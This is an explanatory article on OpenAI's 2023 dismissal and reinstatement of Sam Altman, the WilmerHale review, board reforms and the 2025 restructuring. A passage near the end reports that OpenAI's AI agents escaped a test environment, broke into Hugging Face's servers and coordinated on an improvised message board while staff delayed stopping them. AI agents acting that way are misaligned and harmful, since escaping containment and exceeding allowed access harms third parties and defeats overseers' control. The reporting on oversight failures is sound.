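# OpenAI's answer to doubts about Sam Altman's candor: the WilmerHale review and the board reforms

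## Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and his colleagues, and by Tuesday night he had his job back. Three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats. Over the next six months OpenAI responded to the doubts this left with a review by the law firm WilmerHale, new directors and new governance rules. In the same period, two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, defended the outcome in The Economist.

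At the time, almost nobody outside the boardroom knew what the directors' complaints about Altman were. Much of the evidence came out only in 2025 and 2026, through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company of betraying its charitable mission. Musk's side chose many of the documents, so the record is partial. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but its task was to rule on Musk's claims, not on whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

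### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, so it set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced that the nonprofit's board would control the new company. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area, benefits all of humanity. Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the company's charter came first, even at the expense of their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

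Investors therefore had no vote on who ran OpenAI. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board. It did have approval rights over mergers and changes to OpenAI's structure, according to court documents examined by the technology news site GeekWire.

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. But the directors depended on Altman, whom they supervised, for information. Directors of a company with shareholders can at least look at profits and the share price. A board that has to judge whether a company is building a powerful technology safely has no such number, and it learns most of what it knows from the executives. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

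The prior board, in office on 17 November 2023, had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three independent members voted to remove Altman.

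Four votes were a majority only because three other directors had left earlier in 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. Sutskever later agreed under oath that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

### The charge

OpenAI (2023) explained the dismissal in a notice published on the Friday. After a "deliberative review process", the board had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered it in exercising its responsibilities. It no longer had confidence in him. The directors gave no example. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

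Candor here means a chief executive's duty to give directors true and sufficiently complete information. A chief executive can fail in that duty without breaking a law or releasing a dangerous product. An omission may be enough, or a habit of telling different people different things. Finding the accounts in order and the products safe would therefore not settle whether Altman had been candid with the board. An internal memo that reached the press after the dismissal denied that malfeasance was the reason for it.

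David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made a similar argument to the jury in Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was Musk's paid expert and relied on facts supplied by Musk's lawyers, so his testimony bears on what a board is entitled to expect but does not prove what Altman did.

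A charge of this kind is also awkward to defend in public, because there may be no single act to point to and the directors themselves are the best witnesses to what they heard. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" and that the directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

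### What the directors had before them

Some of Toner and McCauley's doubts about Altman's candor came from their own experience. They learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media. In the court papers, Altman replied that the product was a "research preview" built on existing technology and that the board had discussed a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

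The rest came largely from Sutskever, who had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year and took his concerns to the independent directors in the autumn of 2023. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever produced a 52-page memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a partial record of his testimony on 1 October 2025, the memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he expected him to "find a way to make" the directors' discussions "disappear". The board also received a second memo, about Brockman.

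The memo covered several episodes:

- Altman had allegedly misled Murati about a colleague's opinion on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before the Deployment Safety Board, a body that reviewed models before release.
- He had allegedly told Sutskever and a senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.
- He had allegedly retaliated, in subtle ways, after Murati gave him critical feedback.
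- Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had allegedly pushed him out for similar behaviour.

OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, questioned Sutskever about these one by one, and his answers made the memo's evidence look weaker. Most or all of the screenshots were Murati's. The Y Combinator story was Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever had never asked Lightcap about it. Nor had he spoken to Jason Kwon, the colleague in the GPT-4 Turbo episode, or to the human resources witness to the alleged retaliation. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether anyone had followed up on the memo's suggestions of people the directors might want to interview. He called the process that led to the dismissal "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience.

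These failures of verification are serious in a document that helped to remove a chief executive, but Sutskever did not retract its substance. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, adding that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. He did have firsthand knowledge of the Pachocki episode, as one of the two people who had heard the conflicting accounts. Murati later testified to much the same complaint, according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denies the charge. He told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The memo is good evidence that the directors had grounds for worry, but somebody still had to interview the people it named to establish what Altman had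 said to whom.

Almost none of this reached staff or investors. Sutskever testified that, apart perhaps from Murati, he had shown the memo to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it to the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public phrase about candor. People were left to guess. On the Sunday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed colleagues his "best understanding" of events, which traced the affair to Sutskever's having been "increasingly at odds with his boss" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). Scott's explanation presented the board's complaint about candor as a quarrel between two men, and the directors had released nothing that would correct it.

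### Five days

The directors told Murati on Thursday evening that she would take over from Altman. On Friday she called Nadella and Scott with the news, ten to fifteen minutes before Altman learned of his dismissal at noon Pacific time. The announcement went online immediately. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, and Pachocki and a few other researchers followed.

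By Saturday, Scott wrote, a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say that they would resign. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated that absorbing the OpenAI team would cost roughly $25 billion. Investors including Thrive Capital were also reportedly pressing for Altman's return.

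Sutskever testified that over the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. He opposed the merger, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, which they said was inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the 2019 documents, which put the mission above everyone's financial interest, but it was a poor way to win over employees. Sutskever himself thought the answer to whether it would be consistent was "definitely 'No'" at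 that moment. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner complained afterwards that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Murati, whose screenshots filled the memo, was by then reportedly working to rehire them. The talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and that night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

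On Monday 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. Sutskever signed too, and told the court in 2026 that he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. The letter put decisive pressure on the board, but it is weak evidence about whether the charge was true. The signatories had not seen the memo, and many had money at stake because the crisis threatened a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

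### The agreement and the new board

Negotiations over who would replace the directors took up Tuesday. Altman carried out part of them by text message with Nadella, Scott and Smith, and the candidates' names became public when the messages came up at the trial in 2026. GeekWire reported that Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and that Nadella objected to her and another candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March. He testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions.

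By evening Altman was proposing a board of three: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member kept from the existing board. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat, and Taylor would handle the investigation into Altman's dismissal. Smith objected to Summers. "Your future would be decided by Larry," he wrote, adding that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky a choice. Altman replied that he would accept it "given my conversations with him". OpenAI announced the agreement that night.

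Altman helped choose the people who would investigate him, and had talked with at least one of them beforehand. That was a weakness in the arrangement, however honestly Taylor and Summers did the work. But the outgoing directors also had to agree to the names, and Smith's alarm suggests that Microsoft, at least, did not count on Summers to side with Altman. Sutskever, who had strong reason to look for bias, testified that he knew of nothing to make him doubt either man's independence.

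Altman and Taylor set out the terms in messages to staff when the new board took office:

| | Before 17 November | After the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Chief executive and director | Chief executive, no board seat until March 2024 |
| Brockman | President and chair of the board | President, no board seat |
| Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Off the board, role at OpenAI under discussion |
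| Toner, McCauley | Directors | Left the board |
| D'Angelo | Director | Director |
| Taylor, Summers | No role | Chair and director |
| Microsoft | No seat | Non-voting observer |

The new board also promised an independent review of the events, which the departing directors had reportedly demanded as part of the deal. In his message, Altman thanked Taylor and Summers for their help during the crisis, saying they had "put their lives on hold". On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers made up the special committee overseeing the review, and that after interviewing several firms they had chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale to conduct it. D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal and had probably asked for the memo, was not on the committee.

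The committee's immediate task was to find out whether Altman had misled the prior board. The new board also had the harder task of making sure that it would find out if Altman kept something from it, and that a second dismissal would have some prospect of holding. Four members of the prior board had dismissed him under a power the bylaws clearly gave them, but the staff and the largest investor undid the dismissal within five days.

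## The WilmerHale review: what it examined, found and left unpublished

The special committee, Taylor and Summers, retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that the review was complete, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. It released a summary of the findings, a few paragraphs long, with the announcement. OpenAI has published nothing fuller since, and in 2026 two journalists reported that the firm had never produced a written report.

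### How the lawyers worked

Sahni, one of the two partners in charge, had been a federal prosecutor in Manhattan and was about to become WilmerHale's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023). Taylor promised "an effective and timely review" of the events that led to the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023).

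The lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with members of the prior board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. They examined the management and governance issues that had reached the prior board, and others they found themselves. The committee said it had given them the resources and authority for a comprehensive review, and that many current and former employees and directors had cooperated.

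This was far more work than the prior board had done. Sutskever had never spoken to several of the people behind the stories in his memo, and the lawyers could question them. OpenAI did not name the witnesses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers did.

WilmerHale's client was the special committee, which the firm briefed several times on its progress and conclusions. The committee then made a recommendation to the full board, which until that day had only one other member, D'Angelo. The committee also released the summary, so the public has the client's account of what the lawyers found. A firm of WilmerHale's standing would probably have objected to a false account of its work, so what the summary says is likely to be accurate, but the committee chose what to include.

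The lawyers Murphy and Hitchcock write that perceptions of an internal investigation's independence begin with the independence of the board. By that standard, Altman's part in choosing Taylor and Summers is a weakness, though he does not seem to have been pleased with the deal. In text messages that GeekWire published, he called it "bullshit" and said he would take it because he wanted to save the company.

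The timing was a bigger problem than the choice of people. OpenAI had agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, before anyone had investigated him, and in March the committee recommended that the board endorse that decision. If the lawyers had reported that Altman lied to his directors, Taylor and Summers would have had to consider firing him again, when much of the staff had threatened to quit over the first firing. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor, told Bloomberg Law in December 2023 that the inquiry felt "more like a showpiece" to restore the confidence of investors and employees. He said this before the lawyers had found anything, so he was commenting on the incentives, not the work.

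### What the lawyers found

According to the summary, a "breakdown in trust" between the prior board and Altman led to the dismissal. Taylor went slightly further, telling reporters of a breakdown between the board and "Sam and Greg", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Trust can break down because a chief executive misleads his directors, because they wrongly suspect him, or because both sides behave badly. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, noted the same day that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

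The review was more favorable to the prior board than much of the coverage suggested. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The lawyers thus found that the directors had given their real reasons, although many people had assumed during the crisis that the talk of candor was a cover for something else, such as a personal quarrel or a dispute over safety. This finding rules out the idea that the directors invented the charge afterwards or used it as a pretext, but it does not make the charge true, because people can honestly act on a mistaken belief.

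The lawyers also said the directors had not acted out of worry about how safe or secure OpenAI's products were, how fast it was developing them, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This was useful to know after months of rumour about secret breakthroughs and hidden scandals. But the list omits what Altman told his own directors, which was the subject of the complaint, and it covers only the directors' motives. The lawyers may have checked whether OpenAI's products were safe or its accounts in order, but the summary contains no finding on either.

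The finding that safety concerns did not prompt Altman's firing seems inconsistent with Sutskever's memo, which alleged that Altman misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Both can be true if the directors objected to what Altman had allegedly told Murati but were not alarmed by the model itself. The committee did not say whether this was the case, though a brief explanation would have settled it.

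The review criticised how the prior board dismissed Altman. It found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters on a call that the review found the board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). That phrase does not appear in the summary.

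Later evidence, especially Sutskever's own testimony, supports the criticism. The directors put their charge to Altman only after they had dismissed him. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker, reported in April 2026 that the directors pressed him on a call to acknowledge a pattern of deception. People on the call remembered him answering, "I can't change my personality." Altman does not recall saying this, according to *OpenAI #16*, a hostile commentary by the blogger Zvi that quotes the article at length. A hearing before the vote would have let the directors consider his answers before deciding whether to dismiss him.

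### "Did not mandate removal"

The finding that mattered most for Altman's future came at the end. WilmerHale found that the prior board had "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". The lawyers could in principle have come to any of three conclusions about removal, and each would have had different consequences for the two decisions of November 2023:

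| Given Altman's conduct, removal was | The dismissal on 17 November | The reinstatement on 21 November |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Wrong | Right |
| Permitted | Within the board's rights | Within the board's rights |
| Required | Right | Wrong |

If the prior board acted within its discretion and Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, the directors were free to remove him or keep him. On this reading, it was legitimate both for the prior board to dismiss Altman and for OpenAI to take him back four days later.

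Much conduct falls into that middle category. A board may dismiss a chief executive who has told no lies because it dislikes his strategy or cannot work with him, and it may keep one who has misled it if the directors believe that he will stop or that the company cannot do without him. The finding is therefore equally consistent with Altman having always been honest with directors who wrongly suspected him and with his having misled them several times about matters that the lawyers thought serious but not decisive. The committee's summary did not say whether he had misled them, the charge the review was set up to examine.

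Altman's defenders can reasonably reply that lawyers who had found a grave lie to the board would hardly have concluded that his conduct did not mandate removal. This does make it less likely that WilmerHale established a single, flagrant deception, but the prior board had not alleged one, and OpenAI never published the standard by which the lawyers judged what would mandate removal. Farrow and Marantz, who spoke to more than a hundred people, also found no single act that explained the dismissal. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz described an accumulation of smaller episodes that persuaded people like Sutskever that Altman could not be trusted with the technology. Lawyers who considered such episodes one at a time might well find that none of them required his removal.

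D'Angelo's position is better evidence for Altman. He had voted for the dismissal and knew the prior board's case firsthand, and in March 2024 he joined Taylor and Summers in what Taylor called a unanimous conclusion that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He had already accepted Altman's return the previous November, so the March vote did not mark a new change of mind. Still, he did not abstain or resign, as a director who thought the review was a whitewash could have done.

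Much of the press overstated the finding. Good Morning America said the removal "wasn't warranted", and Gerut wrote that the review had found that the board should not have fired Altman, but WilmerHale had reached neither conclusion. The Japan Times (2024) more carefully reported that the review had cleared Altman of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired", though the word "cleared" could still mislead a hurried reader.

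### The missing report

Two years after the announcement, Farrow and Marantz found that the lawyers had delivered their findings only in oral briefings. Farrow said in The Verge's interview *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that they had confirmed this, and that the only document ever released was a press release of about 800 words. On the day of the announcement, reporters had assumed that a report existed. OODA Loop wrote that the lawyers had submitted it that day and that OpenAI had chosen not to publish it. Tech Brew and other outlets later repeated Farrow and Marantz's finding, but they were summarising The New Yorker and did not confirm it independently. Altman's comments to the two journalists are stronger evidence than this repeated coverage, because he discussed who had received the oral briefings and, in the published accounts, did not claim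 that there was also a written report.

Farrow and Marantz also reported that six people involved in the review said it seemed designed to limit transparency, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. In Zvi's retelling, the inquiry concentrated on narrow claims of possible criminality and was aimed at acquitting Altman, when it should have examined his conduct more generally. These allegations come mostly from anonymous people and conflict with OpenAI's description, in which the lawyers had full authority and went beyond the issues that the prior board had raised. Both accounts could be partly right, because lawyers can collect a wide range of evidence and still answer only a narrow question, such as whether Altman's conduct mandated removal.

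Accounts conflict more sharply over which directors heard the findings. When Farrow asked Altman whether the lawyers had briefed anyone besides Taylor and Summers, Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow judged that Altman's answer appeared to be untrue, but allowed that someone might have misinformed Altman.

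The evidence leans against Altman here but does not show that he lied. Farrow said some directors were already complaining that the briefing should have happened, which they would be unlikely to do if they had received it. OpenAI's announcement also mentions briefings only for the special committee. One anonymous source supports Altman, who had stated his account only as his belief. Attendance lists or minutes, if OpenAI kept any, would show who is right. Some directors told The New Yorker that the doubts about the review could lead to "a need for another investigation".

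### Why a company would keep it oral

Companies have ordinary reasons not to publish a report, and sometimes not to write one. The main reason is legal privilege, which lets a client keep its lawyers' confidential advice from opponents and courts. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that boards favour investigations by law firms because privilege protects what the firms uncover, and that publishing the findings is generally not in a company's interest.

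Privilege covers what client and lawyer tell each other in confidence but not the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide an old email by handing it to its lawyers. In July 2025 a magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, ordered OpenAI to give Musk documents about the dismissal, according to MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025). But a report in which experienced lawyers have sorted the evidence and drawn conclusions would help an opponent much more than thousands of emails. If the client shows a privileged report to outsiders, a court may decide that the client has given up the privilege, possibly for related material too. An oral briefing produces no written report for an opponent to obtain.

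OpenAI had good reason to think about this in early 2024. Musk had already sued the company by the time the summary came out, and regulators were looking at its partnership with Microsoft. Leaks were also a danger. Sutskever took precautions with his memo, but journalists and opposing lawyers still got it.

Even so, the risk of litigation explains why OpenAI kept the findings from the public better than it explains the lack of any written record. OpenAI could have had WilmerHale write a confidential report and let each new director read it under the firm's supervision. Three new directors, whose job included overseeing Altman, joined the board on the day the review ended. Without a report, they had to rely on the published summary and whatever Taylor, Summers or the lawyers chose to tell them. Directors who join later depend on those same people, whose memories will fade and who may no longer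 be available.

Farrow compared the review with the investigations of Enron and WorldCom, which he attributed to the same firm and which ended in published reports of hundreds of pages. WorldCom, an American telephone company that went bankrupt in 2002 after a huge accounting fraud, had public shareholders who had lost their money, and prosecutors were already involved. OpenAI, by contrast, was a private company whose prior board had accused nobody of a crime, and a dispute about candor did not call for hundreds of pages. Still, a written report lets outsiders follow the investigators from the evidence to the conclusion and object where they think a step is wrong. Nobody can do this with the WilmerHale review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the investigators found that Altman told no lies, found that he told some that did not matter enough, or decided not to ask.

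James Park, who teaches corporate law at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned in December 2023 that secrecy could also hurt OpenAI by making it look as if it had "something to hide". Farrow would like the law to require written records of internal investigations like this one. He also pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, its shareholders could demand documents about the review under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets them inspect a company's records.

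### The court order of 25 March 2026

In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to keep all evidence of the review from the jury. He argued that it would unfairly prejudice jurors, that it contained hearsay, and that OpenAI had disclosed privileged material selectively. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted the request in part in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), without testing the review's findings.

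The order allowed witnesses to tell the jury that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal. The judge thought this neither surprising nor controversial, since organisations rely on lawyers all the time. But OpenAI's witnesses could not testify that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation" that the company had relied on. She also saw no basis for admitting five exhibits, including the board's resolutions, the press release about the investigation's results and a social media post by Murati.

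She reasoned that if OpenAI used the scope or nature of the investigation to strengthen its case, Musk would be entitled to attack the investigation, and the court would have to hold "a mini-trial" about WilmerHale's work. She did not decide whether the review was thorough or independent, so critics who cite the order as a verdict on the review's quality are mistaken. She applied the same concern about mini-trials throughout the rest of the order, including to the California and Delaware attorneys general's dealings with OpenAI, where she ruled largely for Musk, and to the business of his AI company, xAI, where she ruled partly against him.

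Musk's complaint about selective disclosure points to a problem OpenAI created for itself. Courts are wary of letting a party present its lawyers' conclusions as proof while using privilege to withhold how the lawyers reached them. To make full use of the review before a jury, OpenAI would probably have had to let Musk's lawyers question what WilmerHale had asked, whom it had believed and what it had told Taylor and Summers.

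## The new directors and governance rules

On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced the end of the WilmerHale review and enlarged its board from three directors to seven. Altman regained his seat, and three outsiders joined. The board also announced four changes to its rules. These changes address the doubts about Altman only to the extent that they help directors check what he tells them or keep a dismissal from being reversed.

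### Directors who had run large organisations

OpenAI (2024) published short biographies of the new directors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had run the University of California, San Francisco, and then the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation. She had also led cancer drug development at the biotechnology company Genentech. Nicole Seligman had overseen legal and compliance work at Sony as its general counsel. Before that, she was a litigator whose clients included Bill and Hillary Clinton. Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had earlier run the Facebook app.

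OpenAI said the new directors had led global organisations and dealt with complicated regulation. Taylor said their experience would help the board oversee the company's growth and keep it to its mission. This is a good answer to what went wrong in November 2023, when the prior board acted in a hurry, did not hear Altman's side and failed to foresee that the staff would revolt. A former general counsel knows how to question witnesses and keep a record, and someone who has managed thousands of people has a better idea of how they will react to losing their boss.

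Such experience helps less when the chief executive makes a technical claim. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that she had worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors, The Mendocino Voice reported. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, she had no direct knowledge of the board's discussions, and she seems to have been speaking mainly of the people who replaced Toner and McCauley. But the biographies of March 2024 support her concern, since none of them lists any work on AI safety. If Altman told these directors that a model did not need a safety review, as he allegedly told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, they would have had to ask somebody else whether that was right.

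Altman's return to the board allowed him to attend its meetings and vote. The other six directors could outvote him, but they now had to arrange separate meetings whenever they wanted to discuss him in private. One of the six, Simo, went to work for him in 2025 as head of OpenAI's applications business and is no longer a director.

### The four rule changes

OpenAI described each change in about a line and did not include the texts. The first was a set of corporate governance guidelines. Such guidelines usually cover how often directors meet without the chief executive, whether they may approach staff directly and when they may hire their own lawyers. Clear rights like these would have been useful in 2023, when Sutskever approached the directors in secret. But directors would still need to know what to ask about, and a chief executive has a large say in what reaches the board's agenda.

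The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy. Altman has personal stakes in many technology companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI made a deal for access to posts on Reddit, in which he held shares. The announcement disclosed his stake and said that OpenAI's chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. It is normal for the person with the interest to declare it and step aside. But the process still relies on Altman, because the directors need him to tell them what he owns, and the executive who negotiated in his place worked for him. Ownership had already caused confusion at OpenAI, because Altman was the legal owner of the company's venture fund until the spring of 2024, although OpenAI said he had no financial interest in it.

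Of the reforms, the anonymous whistleblower hotline for all employees and contractors most directly addressed the problem of candor. It could bring complaints like Sutskever's to the directors earlier and from more people. That depends on who reads the reports, which OpenAI did not say in its announcement, and on whether staff trust the hotline to protect them. Anonymous reports are also harder to check than a memo with a named author.

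OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that no other leading developer had published its whistleblowing policy in full.

Finally, the board created more committees, including one on mission and strategy. A committee lets a few directors follow one subject closely and get to know the executives who work on it, so they hear from people other than Altman. But those executives still report to him, and they write most of the papers the committee reads.

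### A safety committee, first with Altman and then without

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI set up its most important board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. Its four members, directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, had 90 days to review the company's safety practices and advise the full board. Altman was therefore helping to judge safety work he was responsible for, and the other three would have had to question his account in front of him.

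OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies machine learning safety, became its chair. Kolter had joined the board the month before. The committee also received authority to delay a model's release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

The committee has used this authority. Kolter told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally requested a delay "two times" and that its requests for more data had held up other models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, he also testified that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best evidence that any of the reforms changed what the company did. But Kolter was describing his own committee's work, and the public does not know which models it delayed or why.

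### The restructuring of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so investors still have no vote on who supervises Altman.

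The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for what Not For Private Gain counts as 20 concessions. Several of them concern the board:

- In decisions on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must leave shareholders' returns aside.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
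- The company must give the Foundation the staff and resources that it reasonably needs.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on the committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.
- Within a year, a second Foundation director besides Kolter must sit on the Foundation's board alone.
- The company must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

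These conditions are firmer than the rules of March 2024, which the board wrote for itself and could rewrite, but they still leave some important judgments to OpenAI. Its board decides whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence, and the company has not explained publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. The coalition wants OpenAI to publish the contract and the board resolution that define the committee's powers.

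Summers left the board in November 2025, after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The resignation had nothing to do with Altman, but it left Taylor as the only director who had served on the special committee and heard WilmerHale's briefings there. Three people joined in 2026. By OpenAI's published list and the announcements since, the Foundation's board now has eleven members:

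| Director | Joined | Background | Role on the company's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | November 2023 | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo | Before 2023 | Chief executive of Quora | Director |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined March 2024 | Chief executive of OpenAI | Director |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Former head of the Gates Foundation | Director |
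| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Retired US Army general, former head of the National Security Agency | Director |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | Machine-learning researcher | Non-voting observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Infrastructure investor | Director |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Founder of the digital bank Nubank | Director |
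| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Chief executive of the bank BNY | Director |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | AI alignment researcher | Non-voting observer |

Nine of the eleven directors sit on both boards. This weakens the Foundation's power to replace the company's directors, because most of the people who would use it would be removing themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap also helps with candor, because Foundation directors who sit on the company's board hear about its business directly instead of waiting for a report to the Foundation.

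Vélez and Vince added to the board's financial experience. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) linked their arrival to a stock market listing that might come in 2027. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain sees as a possible conflict of interest. It also wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation and its safety committee will keep their powers after a listing.

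The appointment of Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, does more to answer Campbell. He also joined the safety committee, and the OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. His appointment appears to meet the condition for a second Foundation-only director, which the coalition had complained was still unmet. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge it by behaviour they can verify. However, the two directors who know most about AI safety have no vote on the company's board, so they influence the company mainly through the committee.

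That committee can act only on what it is told. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed agents using an improvised message board as early as May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

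Nothing in this account suggests that Altman hid the warnings from the directors. Perhaps nobody senior understood them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but it has not said whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes. The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company.

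### The exit agreements of May 2024

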